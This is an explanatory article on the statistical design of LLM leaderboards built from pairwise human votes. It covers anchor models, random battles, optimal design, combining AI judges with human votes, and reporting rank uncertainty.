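Each model appears in three blocks. Each ranking contains three comparisons, and together the rankings cover each of the 21 possible pairs exactly once.

When voters see only two answers, balance means giving every pair the same number of votes. If the models are similar in strength, the estimated gap between any two models' scores has the same standard error. The fitted scores also rank the models by average win rate, even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. Balance doesn't ensure that every model gets similar prompts and voters, so the platform also has to assign those at random.

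Such designs need a fixed pool of models. With 51 models in blocks of three, 425 blocks can cover every pair exactly once. This is impossible with 50 models, where the smallest balanced design has 2,450 blocks and covers every pair six times.

Real leaderboards change constantly. Arena's changelog records new models on one leaderboard or another on 22, 23 and 24 October 2026. Arena's main text leaderboard averages about 102 votes per possible pair, so one new model would need about 43,600 votes to match that average against all 427 existing models. Many of those opponents have retired, and the new votes would come from later prompts and voters than the old ones. A platform with a changing pool therefore has to combine several partial remedies:

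| Design | Error it removes or reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| All models answer the same prompts | Some models get easier prompts | Developers can learn the prompts, and voters judge requests they didn't write |
| Anchor models stay in play | Old and new models have no opponents in common | Visitors see more dated answers |
| A fixed share of battles is random | Some pairs have no votes | Close rivals get fewer votes |
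| Every split of the pool has a minimum number of votes | Gaps between groups are imprecise | Popular pairs get fewer votes |
| The platform recruits voters in set proportions | Voters are unrepresentative or stay silent | Payment |
| Old models return when the prompts change | Old scores reflect old prompts | Votes go to models that few people use |
| The platform publishes every submission | Developers publish only their luckiest variant | Developers reveal unsuccessful models |

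### The same prompts for every model

A platform could have every model answer the same set of prompts, then draw battles from the stored answers. If it draws prompts the same way for every pair, no model gets an easier mix. This can also save computing. With 50 models and 1,000 prompts, the platform generates 50,000 answers, while 100,000 battles with two new answers each would need 200,000.

The number of prompts in the bank limits precision. If one model's chance of beating another varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 100 prompts give a standard error of 2 percentage points, or 14 Elo points, even with unlimited votes. With 2,500 prompts, the standard error falls to about 3 Elo points.

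A fixed prompt bank also goes out of date, and developers can train on it once they know what it contains. Replacing the bank every month with a random sample of visitors' recent prompts would help with both problems, if the visitors agree to share their prompts.

### Anchor models

Exam boards have a similar problem when different groups of students take different versions of a test. If this year's average is four points higher, the students may be better or the test may be easier. One standard design, listed in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), is to give both groups a shared set of questions called an anchor test. If the two groups do equally well on the shared questions, the rest of this year's test was probably easier. Examiners then adjust the scores to account for this, which is called equating.

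On a leaderboard, anchor models can serve the same purpose as the shared questions. If voters in 2024 put an old model 50 points above an anchor, and voters in 2026 put a new model 90 points above the same anchor, the new model leads the old one by 40 points.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that the anchor's strength relative to the other models doesn't depend on when people voted. If the 2026 prompts make the anchor 30 points weaker relative to every other model, the new model's true lead is only 10 points. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to software for equating tests, describes the corresponding assumption for tests, which is that the anchor captures every difference in ability between the groups.

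Using several anchors reduces such errors. If five anchors each shift by about 30 points independently, their average shifts by about 13 points. The platform can also check whether the gaps between the anchors have changed, although small changes are hard to detect. With 1,000 direct votes between two anchors in each period, the estimated change in their gap has a standard error of about 16 points.

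The anchor's strength also affects the ranking. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five AI judges compare all pairs of 22 models on 750 prompts. They then ranked the models using only the comparisons with a single anchor, trying each model as the anchor in turn. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking anchored on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, ordered about 5 of the 231 pairs differently from the ranking based on all comparisons. The ranking anchored on o3, the strongest model, ordered about 21 pairs differently.

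Very strong anchors work badly because they beat nearly every other model. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so those results gave no information about which of the others was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the two models' results against the anchor differ. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest figure for any anchor.

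If the better of two models wins on 55% of the informative prompts, 617 informative prompts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This requires about 1,000 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,400 with o3. Both totals exceed the number of prompts in the benchmark. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair directly when there are only two or three models.

As stronger models come out, a mid-ranked anchor becomes a weak one. The platform therefore has to replace its anchors gradually, keeping each old anchor long enough to compare it with its successor many times. Open-weight models make the best anchors because the platform can run the same copy for years, whereas a company can change or withdraw a commercial service.

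### Spending 100,000 votes on 50 models

A platform that can collect 100,000 votes on 50 models of similar strength could spread them evenly, giving each of the 1,225 pairs about 82 votes. A focused design reserves 20,000 votes for pairs drawn uniformly at random and divides the other 80,000 among pairs of ten leading models. Each pair of leaders then gets about 1,794 votes and every other pair about 16. A third design compares each of five anchor models equally often with the other 45.

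| Design | Standard error of the gap between two leaders | Standard error of the gap between two other models |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Focused, every vote counts equally | 3.6 | 17.2 |
| Focused, every pair counts equally | 15.4 | 17.2 |
| Five anchors (gaps between non-anchors) | 10.4 | 10.4 |

In the third row, the leaders get most of the votes, but the gaps between their scores are twice as uncertain as when votes are spread evenly. This is because, when every pair counts equally, a leader's score depends mostly on its results against the 40 other models, and it has only about 16 votes against each of them.

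If the target ranking counts only results among the ten leaders, the platform can ignore the other votes, and the standard error is 3.7 points. The platform should therefore choose its target before its schedule. Counting every vote equally gives a similar standard error but leaves in place any bias from the uneven schedule.

A single anchor would give a standard error of 10.9 points, only slightly larger than with five anchors. The advantage of five is that the ranking doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities.

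The random battles need to continue for as long as the leaderboard runs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a pair's chance of selection falls towards zero, the error in its estimated win rate can't reliably shrink at the usual rate as the total number of votes grows.

They also simulated 10,000 battles among ten models at a time. They chose 10% of the battles at random and held the rest among the five models with the highest current scores. Their target counted every pair equally. Without weighting the votes, the 90% confidence interval for the worst-affected gap contained the true value in only 40% of trials. Weighting each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection raised this to 88%.

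A platform can also require a minimum number of votes between the two groups for every way of splitting the models in two. With V votes between groups of similar strength, the estimated rating gap between a model in one group and a model in the other has a standard error of at least 347/√V Elo points. Getting this lower bound below 10 points takes about 1,200 votes. Fifty models can be split in more than 500 trillion ways, but standard minimum-cut algorithms can find the split with the fewest votes without checking them all.

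The weakest division is often between one new model and all the others. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes for a new model, the estimated gap between it and any other model has a standard error of at least 11 points.

### Recruited voters and repeated votes

Recruiting a random sample of people, with set numbers from each age group or country, reduces the bias from unrepresentative voters and from people who don't vote. It also lets the platform question the same person several times. Volunteers rarely vote often enough for this. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) notes that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

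Repeated votes from the same person matter if the ranking is supposed to reflect how strongly people prefer each model. Suppose 60% of people favour model A and choose it 88% of the time, while the other 40% favour B and choose it 98% of the time. A wins 54% of the votes. But A's supporters prefer it by 2 units of log-odds and B's supporters prefer B by 4, so B is ahead by 0.4 on average. One vote per person can't reveal this, because the votes would look the same if everyone chose A 54% of the time.

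Aiyer and Shao assume that each person compares the same two models d times on the same task. If A wins W times, one of their estimates of that person's log-odds is

H_W − H_(d−W), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0

The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially as d grows. Aiyer and Shao proved that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. In the example above, though, the estimate puts B ahead only if each person votes at least 12 times.

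The method also takes consistent choices as a sign of strong preference, but a careful voter who only slightly prefers B may choose it nearly every time. Voters may remember their earlier choices, so each repeat should probably use newly generated answers.

### Publishing every submission

Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, treats public and unreleased models differently. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it doesn't stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result. Developers can still test variants privately and release only the best, the practice that Singh and colleagues criticised.

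If Arena published the scores of all variants, readers could estimate how much of the winner's lead came from luck. Developers would lose some secrecy and might test fewer models on the site. Counting only new votes would protect that secrecy, but readers still wouldn't know how many attempts it took to produce the winner.

### Letting a computer choose the comparisons

Optimal design treats the choice of comparisons as a mathematical problem. One common version is D-optimal design, which divides the votes among possible comparisons so as to maximise

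log det(sum over comparisons x of π(x) × x xᵀ)

Here π(x) is the share of votes that comparison x receives. For a comparison between models i and j, x is a list with 1 for model i, −1 for model j and 0 for every other model. The list leaves out one model, whose score is fixed at zero. The determinant is zero if the comparison graph is disconnected, and large when the votes measure every combination of scores well.

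*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related guarantee that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960. For models of similar strength, it means that a D-optimal design minimizes the largest variance of any gap. With m models and n votes, that variance is 4(m − 1)/n. For 50 models and 100,000 votes, this gives a standard error of 7.7 points. The even spread achieves exactly that, so no other schedule can measure every gap more precisely with the same number of votes.

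When the models differ in strength, the best design depends on their scores, which the platform doesn't know at first. The platform can start with an even spread of comparisons and adjust the schedule as the scores become clearer, with the usual precautions for adaptive pairing.

A developer who only wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should compare the two directly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* compared this design with an indirect one in simulations, using a statistical model fitted to Arena's 2024 votes. In that statistical model, votes between related AI models are more decisive than their scores predict. With 3,000 votes between the two versions, the estimated win rate had a typical error of 0.9 percentage points. When the same number of votes was spread over unrelated opponents, the error was 2.7 points, and most of it was bias that more votes wouldn't remove. For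 the leaderboard as a whole, allowing for similarity between AI models reduced the number of votes needed by only about 2.5%.

Optimal design can help more with reward models, because ordinary comparisons may make it impossible to separate the effects of some features. In the earlier example, the more accurate answer was 100 words longer in every pair. If it is instead 100 words shorter in a share s of the pairs, the determinant is 4s(1 − s), which is zero when s is 0 and highest when s is one half. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% interval for the effect of length is about ±0.7 if the more accurate answer is shorter in 10 pairs, and about ±0.14 if it is shorter in 500.

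Researchers have proposed several methods for choosing which data to collect for preference training. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) selects the comparisons. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also selects who should judge each one, since some people give more informative answers than others. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends the approach to ranked lists, but leaves training reward models for language models to future work.

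These designs are best only if their assumptions are right. If the list of features leaves out humour, the computer will not select comparisons to test whether humour matters. Some randomly chosen comparisons are useful here too, because they can show that the list is incomplete.

### Combining AI judges with human votes

AI judges are much cheaper than human voters but have their own biases. Prediction-powered inference uses an AI judge to reduce the noise in human votes without adding the judge's bias.

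Suppose people compare models A and B on 500 prompts and prefer A on 55% of them. An AI judge prefers A on 66% of the same prompts, but on only 63% of 20,000 prompts from the same source. The judge is clearly biased towards A. But the drop from 66% to 63% also suggests that the 500 prompts happened to suit A. The corrected estimate is

human share + λ × (judge's share on all prompts − judge's share on the human-rated prompts)

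The judge's bias cancels because it affects both of the judge's shares equally. λ controls how much weight the judge gets. If the judge and the human voters agree on 80% of prompts, the best λ here is about 0.63, and the estimate is 55 + 0.63 × (63 − 66), or about 53%. The standard error falls from 2.2 to 1.8 percentage points, as it would with about 280 extra human votes. If they agreed on only 65% of prompts, using the judge would reduce the error only as much as about 40 extra votes.

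Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, used this idea to calculate a range of possible ranks for each of 12 models from Chatbot Arena. They compared the results with those from 6,336 human votes. When GPT-4 was the only judge, the most likely rank differed from the one based on the 6,336 votes for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. When they added 990 human votes to GPT-4's judgments, it differed for 3.

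Their method assumes that the votes come from fixed distributions, so it doesn't allow for adaptive pairing. Sargent and colleagues' PP-Rank allows for it by weighting each human vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection. It also uses the judge to reduce the extra noise from rarely selected pairs.

In simulations with 10,000 votes and 30,000 further prompts for the AI judges, PP-Rank cut the mean squared error of the scores by 36% compared with using the weighted votes alone. It also made it easier to identify the best of ten models:

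| Method | Trials that correctly certified the best model |
|---|---|
| Votes spread evenly | 38% |
| Votes aimed at models that might be best | 52% |
| The same aim, plus AI judges | 74% |

A reward model supplied the "human" votes in these simulations, and real people may be harder to predict. In a separate simulation, Sargent and colleagues measured how much AI judges could cut the cost of running expensive models without making the ranking less precise. A perfect judge, given the true win probabilities, saved 53%, one halfway between perfect and useless saved 14%, and a useless one saved almost nothing.

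A newly released model has no human votes. In *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate such a model's score from AI judgements by learning how each judge differed from people on older models. They assume that each judge's biases stay the same and depend only on recorded features, such as length, that also appeared in older answers. They also show that extra AI judgements can't remove the uncertainty in the older models' human scores. On Chatbot Arena data, their method estimated models' human scores and positions more accurately than competing methods, and its intervals were narrower on average. Such an estimate is useful as a provisional score, but the model still needs human votes.

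### What should the leaderboard report?

A leaderboard should state its target ranking in enough detail for readers to judge whether it suits them. For example, the target might count all currently available models equally, use prompts from the past three months, and weight voters to match adult AI users in ten countries. A reader who wants a model for legal work in Spanish would then know that the ranking measures something else.

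A leaderboard should also show which ranks each model could hold given the votes. Sargent and colleagues found that the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. The top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

Arena calculates this rank spread from each model's own confidence interval, although the standard error of each gap would be more exact. The width of the range also depends on how many claims the leaderboard wants to be right about at once. With the even spread of 100,000 votes over 50 models, the required leads are roughly:

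| Claim | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| One model is better than another, for a pair chosen in advance | 15 points |
| Two models' separate 95% intervals don't overlap, as in Arena's method | 21 points |
| Every order that the leaderboard reports is right, with 95% confidence | 31 points |

The last row suits a public leaderboard because readers look through the whole list and notice the most interesting differences, rather than choosing one pair in advance. For this purpose, Sargent and colleagues set a model's best possible rank at one plus the number of models shown to be better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number shown to be worse.

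Rank intervals don't show how the ranking would change with a different target. The platform can show this separately by refitting the scores with other reasonable choices, such as using only recent votes, weighting each developer equally, or not correcting for style. If a model drops from 2nd to 9th when old votes are removed, readers should know. Another check, using Oyarhoseini and colleagues' framework, is to remove, reverse or add a few votes, which mainly shows how close the scores are.

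Outsiders can repeat these checks only if the platform releases enough data. They need the number of battles for each pair, the pair's chance of selection at the time, the battles that ended without a vote, and an anonymous code for each voter. The Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* had no voter identities, so outsiders can't use it to check whether a few people cast many of the votes.

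### Rankings that represent minorities

Even a ranking based on perfect data can serve a large group badly. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. In another, everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Every pairwise win rate is the same in both populations, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models from a to f in both, even though 40% of people in the first population like a least.

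If people try only the top three models, this ranking works well in the second population, but 40% of people in the first would try only the three models they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the first population, 40% of people prefer f to a, b and c. The top three is therefore unstable, because 40% is more than one-third. Replacing c with f makes it stable, since everyone's favourite is then on the list.

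Haghtalab and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences resembled Arena's rankings for 20 prompt categories. When users kept close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five were unstable. When users' tastes varied widely within each category, every Bradley–Terry list was stable, because no large group of users wanted the same model that the list left out. The researchers' own rankings were stable throughout.

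To produce such a ranking, the platform must ask each user for a number of comparisons that grows roughly in proportion to k, and choose them based on the user's earlier answers. That is difficult with visitors who vote two or three times and leave. The ranking also needs a clear label, because a higher position would no longer mean that most people prefer a model. In the example, f would be in the top three even though 60% of people like it least.

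### Random battles and impatient visitors

Visitors come to a voting site partly to try the best models. In the example with 50 models, only 36% of battles include at least one of the ten leaders when battles are spread evenly, compared with 87% under the focused design. Arena's policy allows extra battles for leading models but sets no minimum share of random battles.

If every pair counts equally, random pairing would have to lose about three-quarters of its visitors before the gaps between the leaders became as uncertain as under the focused design. But the ranking may become biased if the people who leave have different tastes from those who stay. Paid voters could judge the less appealing pairs, so visitors would see more of the popular battles.

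Openness can also conflict with fairness. Releasing prompts and votes lets outsiders check the ranking, but gives developers material for training models to do well on it. A platform can reduce this problem by publishing pair counts and selection probabilities immediately and releasing prompts only after it stops using them.
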